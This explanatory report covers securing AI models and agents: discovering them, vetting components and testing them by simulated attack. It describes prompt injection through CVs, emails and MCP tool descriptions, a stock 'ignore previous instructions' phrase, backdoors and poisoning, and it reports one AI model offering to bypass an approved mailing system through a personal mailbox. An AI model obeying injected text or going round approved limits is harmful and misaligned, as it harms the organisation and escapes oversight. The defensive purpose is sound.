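# Securing AI models and agents as a separate layer: discovery, supply chain vetting and attack simulation

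## What conventional security covers and what models and agents add

AI security is the protection of AI systems against people who want to steal from them, break them or turn them against their owners. Much of it is ordinary computer security applied to a new kind of software, but in recent years organisations have added different functions, which vendors now sell as a separate layer. AI discovery means finding the AI models and agents that an organisation runs. AI supply chain vetting means checking what comes from outside before it goes into an AI system: models, data, code libraries and the components that agents load. Attack simulation, or AI red teaming, means attacking an organisation's own model or agent to learn how it behaves.

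All of these have earlier counterparts in conventional security, which here means application security (finding and fixing flaws in code) and network security (controlling and monitoring connections).

### The conventional functions

An asset inventory is a list of an organisation's machines, programs, accounts and data stores, ideally with a named owner for each. Security teams build it from purchase records, cloud accounts and software that scans the network for devices that respond. They need it because they can't patch a server they don't know about.

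Code scanners search a program's source code for patterns that tend to cause security problems, such as a database query built directly from user input. Most programs consist largely of third-party libraries, and dependency scanners compare the names and version numbers of those libraries with public lists of known vulnerabilities. Both kinds of finding can be traced to a specific line of code or library version, and the fix is usually obvious.

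In a penetration test, the owner of a running system hires testers to try to break into it within agreed limits and report how they got in. The owner fixes the weakness and the testers try again. Firewalls and endpoint monitoring run continuously. A firewall sits between networks and allows or blocks connections according to rules about addresses, ports and protocols. Endpoint monitoring software records which programs start on laptops and servers and what they access, and raises an alarm when, for example, a word processor launches a command shell.

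All of this still applies when the software contains a model, because the model runs on a server and anyone who takes over the server gets the model too. *Securing AI*, a Google Cloud guide for security chiefs by Chuvakin, Stone and Popova-Jones, lists similarities and differences between AI security and conventional security in each domain. Inventory, vulnerability scanners, penetration testing tools and network controls are among the similarities.

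### Models, agents and what connects them

A hypothetical firm sells kitchen appliances online and uses an AI agent to answer customers' emails, look up orders and grant small refunds. The agent's main model is open-weight (anyone can download its weights and run it). The firm downloaded it from a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on old support tickets. A second model runs on its maker's servers. The agent sends it long or foreign-language complaints through an API (a programming interface) and gets summaries back. Two MCP servers connect the agent to the firm's other systems. One, written by the firm's own developers, reads the order database and issues refunds. The other, written by an outside developer, reads and sends email.

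Model weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that a model learns in training and that determine its behaviour. The appliance firm has its main model's weights on its own disk, so it can test, alter and copy the model as it likes. An attacker who downloads the same original model can do this too. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the term "model control" for the ability to change a model's weights. An attacker with model control can strip out a model's refusals or plant new behaviour and offer the result for download. Attackers can also use open models to prepare attacks on closed ones, because some attacks work on both. The firm can see only the inputs and outputs of the model behind the API.

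An agent is software in which a model repeatedly chooses actions and tools carry them out. A tool is a function the model can call, such as "look up order" or "send mail". For example, when an email arrives, the agent's program combines its standing instructions, the email and a list of available tools into one text, the prompt. The model returns text that names a tool and gives its inputs. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again, until the model returns a reply instead of another action. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) also includes planning and memory across turns in its definition. Memory matters for security because a document stored today can change what the agent does in an unrelated session weeks later.

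An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common format that lets agents use tools their developers didn't write. Each server gives the model plain-language descriptions of its tools. A malicious server can hide instructions in these descriptions, as Chu points out, and the agent cannot tell such a server from a legitimate one.

This is one form of prompt injection, in which a model receives text as data but follows it as an instruction. The term dates from 2022. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of recruitment software that asks a model to score a CV. The candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve him for interview. At the appliance firm, the line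 would be in a customer's email and ask for a refund. The customer would need neither a password nor a bug in the firm's code. David C measures the possible damage by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. At the appliance firm, those tools are the refund function and outgoing mail.

### Learned behaviour, no boundary, varying output

The case for a separate layer rests on three properties of models. Their behaviour is learned, so reviewers can't check it by reading source code. They don't enforce a boundary between instructions and data. The same input can also give different outputs.

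A developer can trace a double refund in the firm's order system to a line of code, but can't do the same when the support model promises refunds that the firm does not offer. The same code runs a well-behaved model and a badly behaved one. The difference lies somewhere in the weights, which came out of the training data. Chuvakin and colleagues describe AI systems as relying on data for their programming, so anyone who can change the data can change the program without touching its code. Doing so is called data poisoning, and it can leave a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

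Vassilev and colleagues say that conventional scanning of model files catches some supply chain problems, but that finding a poisoned model takes new methods. They also note that mathematicians can prove some cryptographic schemes secure under stated conditions, while no such proofs exist for widely used machine learning algorithms. Developers adopt most defences for these algorithms because they appear to work. For now, Vassilev and colleagues advise treating a model as an untrusted component and designing the application around it.

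Language models lack the boundary between instructions and data that databases use to prevent SQL injection, an attack nearly thirty years old. SQL is the language in which programs query databases. If a website pastes a visitor's text straight into a query, the visitor can type a fragment of SQL and the database will run it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the query and the visitor's text separately, so the database engine never interprets the text as a command. A language model instead receives standing instructions, email and tool descriptions as one sequence of tokens (fragments of words) and predicts the next token from all of them. Developers can mark which parts are data or train the model to give priority to instructions. David C grants that such measures make attacks harder, but doubts that any of them can separate instructions from data as parameterised queries did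 for SQL.

Others have treated the two attacks as more alike. Vassilev and colleagues call the underlying flaw similar to the one behind SQL injection. Google, in the summary of its Secure AI Framework (SAIF), went further and suggested that organisations adapt SQL-style mitigations such as input sanitisation. The flaws are similar, and David C concedes that the CV example looks like data running as an instruction. The case for using similar mitigations is weaker. SQL has a fixed grammar, whereas an attacker can rephrase "ignore previous instructions" in endless ways, so a filter that blocks known phrases will always miss some.

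David C prefers to think of the model as a "confused deputy", an old security term for a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges gets to act for them. His main remedy is to set hard limits, outside the model, on what the system can do. Conventional security already includes ways to build such limits, which is one reason people dispute the need for a separate layer.

A language model's output varies because the model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. So the agent may refuse a malicious email one day and obey an identical one the next. If an injection has a 2% chance of working on each independent try, a tester who runs it ten times has about an 82% chance of seeing no successes (0.98 to the tenth power), while an attacker who keeps trying will eventually get through.

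Chuvakin and colleagues list non-determinism among the reasons why AI systems may be more vulnerable. It is probably the weakest of the three differences, because conventional programs also have intermittent faults and an operator can largely turn off the randomness in a model's output. But that only makes the answer repeatable for the exact same prompt, so an attacker who changes a word may still get a different answer.

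### The functions side by side

The table pairs each AI function with its conventional counterpart.

| Conventional function | AI function | What each examines | What counts as a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset inventory | AI discovery | Inventory: machines, programs, accounts, data stores. Discovery: models, datasets, agents and MCP servers, including shadow AI (AI that staff use without approval) | Inventory: a device or program missing from the list. Discovery: a model or agent missing from the list, or one with no owner |
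| Dependency scanning | AI supply chain vetting | Scanning: names and versions of code libraries. Vetting: weights, training data, libraries, MCP servers, and agent skills (packages of instructions that an agent loads for a task) | Scanning: a version with a published vulnerability. Vetting: malicious code in a model file, a file that differs from the maker's original, signs of a backdoor, hidden instructions in a tool description |
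| Penetration testing | Attack simulation | Testing: running programs, networks and logins. Simulation: what a finished model or agent does with hostile input | Testing: a route into the system that others can repeat. Simulation: a harmful response or action, with an attack success rate (the share of simulated attacks that reach their goal) |

At the appliance firm, an ordinary inventory would show the server running the support model, but might well miss that the program on it reads strangers' emails and can pay out money. A dependency scan would pass the outside developer's MCP server if its libraries were up to date, whatever its tool descriptions contained. To record what the AI functions find, the field has extended the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of components, into an AI bill of materials (AIBOM).

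Firewalls and endpoint monitoring also have a counterpart for models and agents. Vendors call it runtime security, and it monitors prompts, outputs and agents' actions as they happen. A firewall can miss an attack that uses permitted connections. For example, if an injected instruction makes an agent email out a customer's address, the firewall registers a permitted program connecting to a permitted mail server.

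### From threat lists to product modules

The first widely backed attempt to define machine learning security as a separate field came in October 2020, when Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) presented the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. Microsoft drew up this table of attack techniques with MITRE, the American non-profit organisation behind ATT&CK, the standard catalogue of techniques against ordinary networks. In Microsoft's survey, 25 of 28 businesses said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems, though the sample was small and Microsoft sells security tools. The announcement contained both sides of the later argument over whether AI needs a separate security layer. Microsoft called the protection of machine learning an information security problem and laid the matrix out like ATT&CK so that analysts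 would not have to learn a new framework, but it also described the attacks as inherently different from those on corporate networks. It found that, in practice, attackers combined conventional techniques such as phishing with techniques aimed at the model.

MITRE and its partners renamed the matrix ATLAS in 2021, according to the University of South Australia. MITRE describes ATLAS as complementary to ATT&CK. ATLAS later expanded to cover language models, and MITRE's listed cases from 2023 include an indirect prompt injection through ChatGPT plugins that let an attacker steal a user's chat history.

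Google launched its Secure AI Framework (SAIF) in June 2023. The first of its six elements extends existing security foundations to AI, and the fifth includes red team exercises, so SAIF reads more as an extension of conventional security than as a separate structure. NIST distinguishes AI security from conventional security more sharply. Its taxonomy, an earlier edition of which was Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues' *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024), covers attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. The 2025 edition leaves attacks on the platforms where models run to conventional taxonomies. However, Vassilev and colleagues note that AI is software and inherits many weaknesses of the ordinary software supply chain.

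The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community best known for its list of the ten leading risks in web applications, keeps a similar list for language models. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* gives the first five risks in the 2026 edition, in order, as prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, "excessive agency" (giving a model too much power to act), supply chain and poisoning. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that backs the project, says this is the first edition to weigh the community's ranking against a large body of incident data. He adds that the ranking and the data agree most clearly on excessive agency.

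Agents have had their own list of security risks since December 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, explain that the language-model list already covered excessive agency, but its makers wanted to go deeper once chatbots became software that plans and acts. Several of the ten entries on the agent list would be hard to place in a conventional security catalogue, including hijacked goals, poisoned memory and agents that persuade their human supervisors to approve harmful actions. Any network defender would recognise others, such as abuse of identities and privileges or unexpected code execution.

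None of these frameworks divides the work into discovery, vetting and simulation. ATLAS sorts by the attacker's tactics, NIST by the type of system, its life-cycle stage and the attacker's goals and means, and OWASP by risk. The division does match vendors' product catalogues. HiddenLayer sells modules for AI discovery, AI supply chain security, AI attack simulation and AI runtime security, and pairs each with a customer's question, starting with "Where is my AI?" It claims that "legacy tools cannot solve" the gaps behind these questions, and supports this with testimonials from security executives rather than measurements. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* maps the features of a rival product, Prisma AIRS, to OWASP's entries one by one. It matches agent discovery to the entry on supply chains, and the monitoring of agents' behaviour to the entries on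 misused tools and privileges.

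## Finding the models and agents an organisation runs

A complete entry in an AI inventory lists the model or agent, where it runs, the data and tools it can reach, and the person responsible for it. Security teams gather this information from staff declarations, source code, cloud accounts, running containers, network traffic, endpoints (laptops and other machines people work on) and records of identities and permissions. No single source covers everything, and a few kinds of AI appear in almost none of them.

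### Asking staff

The cheapest way to find the AI an organisation runs is to ask people what they use. A questionnaire or a register of tools can record facts that scanners can't detect, such as what a tool is for and who depends on it. Asking works only if people know the rules and answer honestly.

Many workers don't tell their employers that they use AI. In a Deloitte survey covered by ITPro's *Workers are so keen on using AI at work*, 63% of British workers had used generative AI for work, and 31% said they used it without their employer's knowledge. In addition, 64% worried that managers would think AI could do their jobs, which is a good reason not to disclose their use on a questionnaire.

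Other surveys found higher rates of unapproved use. Microsoft research from late 2025 found that 71% of UK employees had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work, according to ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'*. City AM's *Controlling the sprawl of shadow AI* cites a 2026 study by Okta, which sells login software, that put the figure at 55% of UK knowledge workers and found that 96% of UK executives believed they could see which AI tools people used. Thomson Reuters found that 34% of professionals across industries admitted using unsanctioned tools.

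These surveys asked different people different questions. An employee may use an unapproved tool with her manager's knowledge, which counts under Microsoft's question but not under Deloitte's. Microsoft and Okta also sell products for managing the problem. A firm can't assume any of these percentages applies to it, but even the lowest would leave large gaps in a staff register.

IBM tries to link shadow AI to harm in its annual study of data breaches. The share of organisations in the sample with security incidents involving shadow AI rose from 20% to 43% in the 2026 edition, ComplexDiscovery reports, and 68% of all the organisations studied had no AI governance policy. All 602 organisations had suffered a breach, according to Cybersecurity Dive, so the 43% figure doesn't measure a typical firm's risk. Part of the rise may also come from firms looking harder for shadow AI. Emerging Europe's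 *Policy without control* adds that IBM sells the identity, encryption and automation products that its findings favour.

The NCSC expects shadow AI to persist because staff adopt new services faster than employers can assess them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*. In its guidance on unapproved technology in general, the NCSC advises against blaming the people who use it. If a firm punishes one employee, others will be reluctant to report their own tools, and the security team will know less about what staff are using.

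### Source code and cloud accounts

A code search looks for signs such as a model provider's library, a model's name or a stored prompt. Many agents also read their list of MCP servers from a file in the project folder, as Canale and Soulis note in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of agents on Windows laptops. At the appliance firm, a search would find the program that runs the support agent and the MCP server that issues refunds, and identify the developers who wrote them.

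The search covers only code saved in a shared repository, so it misses a short script that an analyst keeps on her desktop. It also shows what developers meant to run, which may differ from what runs. Programs often read the model's name, or the address of the service that supplies it, from a setting at start-up. Changing that setting can send an agent's requests to another provider or to a model on the same laptop as the agent.

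Cloud providers keep records of what each customer has switched on. A security team can search these records for hosted models, rented graphics processors and large stores of model weights, and can check the bills for AI services. This finds systems that have no code in the firm's repositories. But a general-purpose virtual machine with an open-weight model on it looks the same in these records as any other virtual machine.

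Accounts that staff open themselves don't appear in the firm's cloud records or invoices. In Deloitte's survey, 17% of workers paid for at least one generative AI tool with their own money, and ITPro puts their combined spending at £958 million.

### Running containers

Many organisations run their server software in containers, packages that hold a program and everything it needs. Kubernetes is the usual system for starting containers and spreading them over a group of machines, called a cluster. In July 2026 Google released k8s-aibom, an open-source program that looks for AI in a Kubernetes cluster. *Securing the AI supply chain on GKE* (Messenger, 2026) describes how it works.

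The program monitors the cluster's records of what is running. It compares each workload's container image (the stored package from which the container starts), environment variables and start-up command with a set of patterns. These patterns cover model-serving software (such as vLLM and Ollama), agent frameworks, databases that supply documents to models, and training jobs. The program writes its findings to an AIBOM. Because identical clusters produce identical files, engineers can compare today's file with last week's to see which AI components have changed.

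Each finding has one of three confidence levels. If the appliance firm's start-up command names its open-weight model, the finding is "declared". If the command names no model but the image matches the pattern for vLLM, the finding is "inferred". If a workload clearly contains AI but the program can't determine the exact model or version, the finding is "unresolved". Messenger says this label flags the workload for a security review.

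Because the program reads the cluster's records, developers don't have to register anything or change their code, and the program needs no special privileges on the machines. But it depends on names and settings, and an ordinary Python container that calls a remote model may contain nothing that matches its patterns. A declared model name doesn't prove which model is running either, because someone can load altered weights under the original name. Messenger's announcement reports no test of how many AI workloads the program finds or misses. The program also can't detect anything outside the cluster, including on laptops.

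### Network traffic

Most AI services are reached over the internet, so an organisation can look for them in its logs of the outside services its machines contact. A connection usually begins with a DNS lookup, which turns a service's name into a numerical address. A DNS filter or web proxy logs the name and checks it against a catalogue of AI services. This works even for web chatbots, which users don't have to install.

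DNSFilter, a company that sells DNS filtering, compared its logs with what IT staff believed about employees' use of AI. In its survey, 0.5% of IT staff said that employees used more than 10 AI tools for work. Of the more than 43,000 North American organisations whose networks it filters, 15.2% connected to more than 10 AI vendors over two business days in August 2026. The second figure is about 30 times the first, according to Help Net Security's *Companies are spending more on AI governance and getting less control* (2026).

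That ratio probably exaggerates the gap, because respondents counted tools used for work, while the logs counted vendors that a network contacted, including through chat windows embedded in ordinary web pages. The typical network in the logs connected to five vendors, which fits the three to five tools that 55.3% of respondents reported. So the typical answer was about right, and the survey and the logs differ on how many organisations use a large number of AI services.

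Network logs also have gaps. They usually don't show which program opened a connection, so an unapproved script looks the same as an approved application that calls the same provider. They miss laptops used outside the office, unless those laptops run the proxy's software, and they miss local models, which send nothing over the network. An agent can also reach its model through a relay, a server that passes requests on under its own name, and the catalogue may not list that name. Canale and Soulis report that Microsoft's discovery product lists more than 31,000 applications and by design can't discover one that isn't on the list.

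Encryption makes models and agents harder to find. Until recently, an encrypted web connection carried the server's name in clear text. The Encrypted Client Hello standard, published in March 2026, hides the name, although DNS lookups and IP addresses can still identify the server.

Researchers can learn more from encrypted traffic by studying its packets. Models send their answers in small pieces, and the sizes and timing of the packets differ between systems. Canale and Soulis cite AgentPrint, a method that achieved an F1 score of 0.866 in identifying which agent had produced a stretch of traffic. F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) with recall (the share of targets that a method finds), and 1 is perfect. To use such a method, an organisation would need recording equipment on the network path and a trained model, and it still wouldn't learn which employee was behind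 the traffic. Similar methods can infer what a conversation is about, which is more than an inventory should collect.

Monitoring a company's own network and machines does not cover employees' personal phones. In a survey of 1,005 US workers by the automation company Zapier, 26% said they had used a personal device or account to reach AI tools their employer restricted, according to Boston 25 News' *79% of workers have entered sensitive info like logins into AI*. Blocking a service at the firewall may therefore remove it from the logs without ending its use.

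### Models exposed to the internet

An organisation can also scan its own internet addresses from outside, as an attacker would. Ollama is free software for running open-weight models on local hardware. By default, only programs on the same machine can reach it, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet. *Silent Brothers*, a study by security researchers at SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning firm Censys, counted 175,108 exposed Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days.

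That is a cumulative count, and it can't be compared with the result of a one-day scan. A host that appears only once stays in the total, so the total can only rise. Here, 36% of the hosts appeared exactly once, while the 13% that appeared more than 100 times accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. If the scanners identified hosts by address, a home computer whose internet provider keeps changing its address would also count several times.

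SentinelLABS recorded 7.23 million observations over 293 days, or about 24,700 per day. Each host found on a given day adds at least one observation, so SentinelLABS found at most about 24,700 different hosts on an average day. The headline host count is at least seven times that, so if someone else's one-day scan found 25,000 hosts, that would not be evidence that exposure had fallen.

Over 48% of the hosts advertised tool calling, which shows only that their models can request a tool. Whether the tool runs depends on the program that called the model, so SentinelLABS goes further than the evidence when it describes these hosts as able to execute code and reach outside systems. The figure is better read as the share of hosts with models that could drive an agent than as the share running one.

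An outside scan also misses every Ollama installation that has kept the default setting. For those, someone has to look on the machine itself.

### Agents on laptops

Canale and Soulis cite measurements by the security vendor Snyk from nearly 10,000 developer environments, where 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed. They expect unapproved AI on laptops to grow quickly, because agents write scripts and automations that nobody has approved, and some of these call models themselves. They put the argument into a simple equation:

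X(t+1) = (1 − δ + σφ) · X(t) + ρ · A(t)

X is the number of unapproved items in month t, and A is the number of employees who use unapproved agents. Each month, each of those employees creates ρ new items, and the firm retires a share δ of the existing ones. A share φ of the items are agents or call models, and each of these creates σ more items per month. If σφ is larger than δ, X grows exponentially.

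In one of Canale and Soulis's illustrations, σφ is 0.10. If a firm retires 5% of the items each month, its stock grows by at least 5% a month. If it retires 15%, the stock levels off at ten items per employee. The values are invented, and Canale and Soulis say they know of no measurement of σ. The equation gives a firm a reason to find and retire such items, but it doesn't predict how many there will be.

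Agent Detector is an open-source Windows program built to find out what can be detected. Its developers sorted agents into nine classes and the evidence on the machine into six kinds: software identity (file names, folders and publishers' signatures), running processes, network connections, installation records, configuration files, and usage history kept by Windows and the tools.

| Class of agent | Examples | Main evidence |
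|---|---|---|
| Command-line coding agents | Claude Code, Codex CLI | Identity, processes, network, configuration, history |
| Desktop agents | Claude Desktop, ChatGPT desktop app | Identity, network, installation, configuration, history |
| Code editors built around AI | Cursor, Windsurf | Identity, network, installation, configuration, history |
| Agents and assistants inside other code editors | GitHub Copilot, Cline | Network, installation, configuration |
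| Local model software | Ollama, LM Studio | All six |
| AI browsers and browser extensions | Perplexity Comet | Identity, installation, history |
| Frameworks for building agents | CrewAI, AutoGen | Network, installation |
| Home-made agents | A script that calls a model in a loop and runs commands | Processes, network |
| Supporting infrastructure | MCP servers, relays, automated browsers | Processes, configuration |

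A conventional software inventory relies on identity and installation records, so it works well for commercial products. But those records contain almost nothing about a home-made agent except the name of the Python interpreter that runs it.

### Behavioural twins

Canale and Soulis argue that holding a connection to a remote service and running commands between messages is not enough to identify a program as an agent. This behaviour seems distinctive, and security software often catches unknown malware by what it does.

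The observable features of a program can be divided into behaviour (the processes it starts, and the number and timing of its connections) and identity (the names of the software and of the services it contacts). Two programs are behavioural twins if they behave identically but differ in identity. For example, an agent might be a script that requests instructions from a model every few seconds and passes commands to a shell, the program that executes typed commands. Its twin behaves identically but contacts an index of software packages instead of a model. A detector that uses only behaviour must classify both the same way, so it either misses the agent or raises a false alarm about the twin.

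Canale and Soulis admit that this is trivially true. How much it matters depends on how closely ordinary programs resemble agents, and on a developer's laptop they can be quite similar. Installing a package with npm, a standard tool for JavaScript programmers, opens encrypted connections and starts shells. Still, agents and ordinary automation may differ in subtler ways. For instance, an agent's next command tends to follow the end of a model's response, and a richer detector could use that timing. The argument is convincing against simple rules about processes and connections, the only kind the study tested.

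Agent Detector therefore combines behaviour with identity, reporting a probable agent when a program has started a shell and is connected to a known model service. It identifies the service behind an address using the Windows DNS cache, which lists recent DNS answers, or address ranges that a provider has reserved for its models. Its catalogue covers 39 tools and has 184 entries for model services. The detector runs every hour and blocks nothing, but users have to acknowledge a notice about unapproved tools.

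### Testing the detector

Canale and Soulis tested the program on one laptop with 12 synthetic agents. Most of these agents contacted a real model service every five seconds with an invalid key, so no model answered, and kept a shell open for harmless commands. The test also included three AI components that were not agents: a program that loaded software for running models, an MCP server on its own, and a client that called a model but had no tools. Nine harmless programs served as controls: three that behaved like agents, five that did ordinary developer tasks, and a script that had inherited a setting for reaching a model service.

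The researchers let each program run for eight seconds, then observed it for 24 seconds, during which Agent Detector scanned three times. They repeated the whole set five times with an ordinary user's rights and five times with an administrator's. They compared Agent Detector with a list of known program names and with two rules based on behaviour. The narrower rule flagged any script interpreter, such as Python, that had an encrypted web connection open and had started a shell. The broader rule applied the same test to every program.

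The table gives the outcome in the majority of the five runs with ordinary rights.

| Detector | Agents detected (of 12) | Harmless programs flagged (of 9) | AI components flagged (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of program names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrower behaviour rule | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Broader behaviour rule | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 3 |

Both behaviour rules flagged all three twins and the npm installation. Outside the controlled test, the broader rule also flagged the laptop's code editor and Windows Explorer. The list of names failed because none of the synthetic agents was a commercial product. Agent Detector's results for the tools actually installed on the laptop matched those of a separate inventory script in all nine cases checked.

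The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. Agent Detector caught two of the 12 agents in only three of five runs. An earlier version had wrongly flagged the script with the inherited setting, and a later one had missed all four agents whose providers share their addresses with other websites. The researchers fixed both faults and reran the same tests, so those five cases are no longer a fair test. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for both precision and recall runs from 0.74 to 1.00. With administrator rights, the score was 11 of 12 because of timing.

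The scoring was also generous, because any finding that a program was communicating with a model counted as detecting an agent, even without evidence that the program acted on the model's output. Agent Detector found 10 of the 12 under a stricter test that required both a model connection and a shell.

The researchers used an AI coding agent to run the tests, and the detector at first attributed one of the test programs' MCP servers to that agent. This was correct, since the agent had started the program, but useless for the experiment. They changed the set-up so that the test programs no longer appeared as the agent's descendant processes.

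### What the detector misses

Agent Detector failed three further tests. It missed an agent that used a relay not listed in the catalogue, an agent that had run for five seconds and stopped before the scan, and an agent inside WSL 2, a feature that runs Linux in a virtual machine on Windows. The study excluded agents that run entirely in a provider's cloud because they leave no trace on the laptop.

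A less obvious failure depends on when the detector scans. Many providers sit behind content-delivery networks, which use the same addresses for many unrelated websites. The detector can link such an address to a model service only while the service's name is in the DNS cache. Canale and Soulis ran 12 agents that each kept one connection open for six minutes, and scanned every 15 seconds. All 12 stayed connected, but the detector couldn't name the service behind any of them after 295 seconds. It could name OpenAI's service for 55 seconds in one repetition, 10 seconds in another and not at all in the third. An hourly scan will usually miss an agent that keeps a single connection open like this, unless its provider has a reserved address range.

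Canale and Soulis used a consumer edition of Windows and synthetic agents. They add that the catalogue needs constant updating because vendors rename products and move folders. Part of the detector also relies on Windows functions that Microsoft doesn't document. They propose a silent trial on a real workforce to measure how common unapproved agents are and how often the detector raises false alarms.

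Continuous logging would catch some of what an hourly scan misses. Sysmon, a Microsoft tool, can record each new process, connection and DNS query as it happens, so a rule could flag a program that contacts a model service and then starts a shell. The study didn't test such a rule. It would catch the five-second agent if the catalogue included its provider, but it would still miss a relay with an unknown name. Microsoft's security software now also looks for local agents, but according to Canale and Soulis it works from a list of products, which leaves out home-made scripts.

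### How much repeated scans help

One of the synthetic agents called its model every ten seconds and closed the connection five seconds later. In a separate experiment, Canale and Soulis scanned that agent at 40 random moments, and the detector reported it 15 times.

Repeating the scan should help. If each scan has a one-in-three chance of finding the agent, the chance that eight independent scans all miss it is (2/3)^8, or about 4%, so at least one would find it about 96% of the time. The measured rate is uncertain, though, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.23 to 0.54. At the lower end, eight scans would find the agent 88% of the time.

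Detection is less likely behind a content-delivery network, because the detector must then catch a shell running at the same moment as the connection. That happened in only 4 of the 40 scans. At that rate, eight scans would have about a 57% chance (1 − 0.9^8) of catching both together at least once.

All of this assumes that the scans are independent, and scans on a fixed schedule often aren't. If an agent runs for the first 20 minutes of every hour, a scan at a random moment has a one-in-three chance of finding it. Hourly scans at ten past will always find it and hourly scans at half past never will, so the other seven scans add nothing. The same problem affected the study's results. Its scans found the intermittent agent in three of five runs with ordinary rights and in none of the five with administrator rights, because both the scans and the agent's calls came at regular intervals and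 a shift of up to a second determined whether a scan caught a call.

Scanning at random times removes this fault. It doesn't help if the agent is idle most of the day, because the one-in-three rate applies only while the agent is working. If the detector can't recognise an agent's relay, no number of scans will find it.

### Identity and permission records

When an employee connects an AI tool to a company mailbox or document store, the platform records which application got access, who granted it and what it may do. A security team can review these grants, along with login records and the accounts that programs use to log in. At the appliance firm, the team would find that the outside developer's MCP server can read and send the company's email.

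Help Net Security reports that in DNSFilter's survey, 46.1% of respondents said an employee had connected an unapproved AI tool to Google Workspace, Microsoft 365 or the company's single sign-on system, and 20.1% said one of these connections had caused a security incident. Among organisations where staff use AI tools for work, 36.8% let employees grant access first and tell the IT department afterwards.

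These records matter most for agents inside hosted business software, such as Microsoft's Copilot in Microsoft 365 or an agent in Salesforce. These agents run on the software company's servers and use data already stored there, so nothing passes through the customer's network or laptops. The Hacker News' *Radio With No Radar* (2026) claims that most agents never touch a gateway, a checkpoint through which a company routes its agents' traffic. The article reads as an argument for products that monitor identities and permissions, so that claim needs better evidence. But a customer's gateway would still miss hosted agents, because they run on the software company's servers.

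In another case from the article, an employee asked an AI assistant to start a mass mailing, which failed because it exceeded a limit on recipients. The assistant was also connected to the employee's personal mailbox and offered to send the emails from there. The employee agreed without noticing that this bypassed the approved system. A list of approved tools would have shown nothing unusual, but a record of the assistant's connections would have shown this second route for sending mail.

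Permission records show what an agent is allowed to do, which may be far more than it ever does. They also miss agents that use a person's identity. For example, an employee can run a script on a laptop under her own login, with a model key she bought herself, without needing a new account or grant.

### Estimating what is still missing

If two methods have searched for the same kind of agent, the overlap between their results gives a rough estimate of how many agents both missed. Ecologists use this technique, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. For example, if an endpoint scan finds 60 agents and a review of permission records finds 50, with 30 in both lists, the two methods have found 80 different agents (60 + 50 − 30).

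The scan found 30 of the 50 agents in the permission records, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all agents, then the 60 it found imply a total of about 100. In general, the estimate is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap: 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. The scan and the records together list 80 different agents, so about 20 are missing from the inventory.

The calculation assumes that being on one list makes an agent neither more nor less likely to be on the other. This is usually wrong for AI discovery, because both methods easily find a well-known commercial agent and both tend to miss a short script with a private model key. When both methods miss the same agents, the estimate is too low. If the firm also has 40 such scripts and neither method finds any of them, the counts are still 60, 50 and 30 and the estimate is still 100, but the true number is 140.

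The estimate can also be too high. This happens if one method mostly covers laptops and the other mostly covers hosted software, because few agents will be on both lists even if each method works well. It also happens if one agent appears under two names and nobody notices the match. Both counts should cover the same period, because agents added or removed between the counts will distort the overlap.

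A second scanner with much the same catalogue of model services therefore reveals little about what the first one missed. A security team would learn more by picking a few dozen laptops at random and checking them by hand with their owners, including for scripts that no catalogue lists.

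## Recording what each AI system is made of

Once a security team knows which models and agents it has, it can record what each one consists of. When someone later finds a fault in a component, the team can look up which systems contain it. This record is called a software bill of materials (SBOM) for ordinary software and an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) for AI systems.

### Why matching versions works for code

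*2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, describes an SBOM as a nested list of ingredients. Each entry gives a component's name, version, producer and identifiers, and a component can contain further components. The edition of 29 July 2026 added a licence and a hash for each component. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing even one byte of the file gives a different string.

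Suppose researchers report a flaw in versions 2.0 to 2.3 of a library that reads email attachments. The appliance firm searches its SBOMs for those versions and finds version 2.2 in the outside developer's MCP server. It installs a corrected version, which removes the flaw. This works because every copy of version 2.2 contains the same code, so a flaw found in one copy is in all of them. The search can raise false alarms, since a program may never use the flawed part of a library, but it rarely misses a known flaw if the SBOM is complete.

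Version numbers are much less useful for models. The appliance firm's fine-tuned model exists nowhere else, so it won't appear on any public list of flaws. Its faults may come from the open-weight model it started from, or from the data used to train that model. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LAION-5B, an open image dataset in which Stanford researchers found many images of child sexual abuse. A company that runs an image generator would want to know whether its model, or that model's parent, was trained on LAION-5B, but a conventional SBOM has no field for this information.

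### The fields of an AIBOM

Two SBOM formats, OWASP's CycloneDX and the Linux Foundation's SPDX, now have fields for AI. CycloneDX puts most of the new information in a model card, which describes a model's purpose, training, performance and limits. SPDX 3.0 has separate profiles for AI and for datasets.

| Information | CycloneDX | SPDX 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A component of type "machine-learning-model", with name, version and supplier | An AI package, with name, version and supplier |
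| Integrity | Hashes | Hashes |
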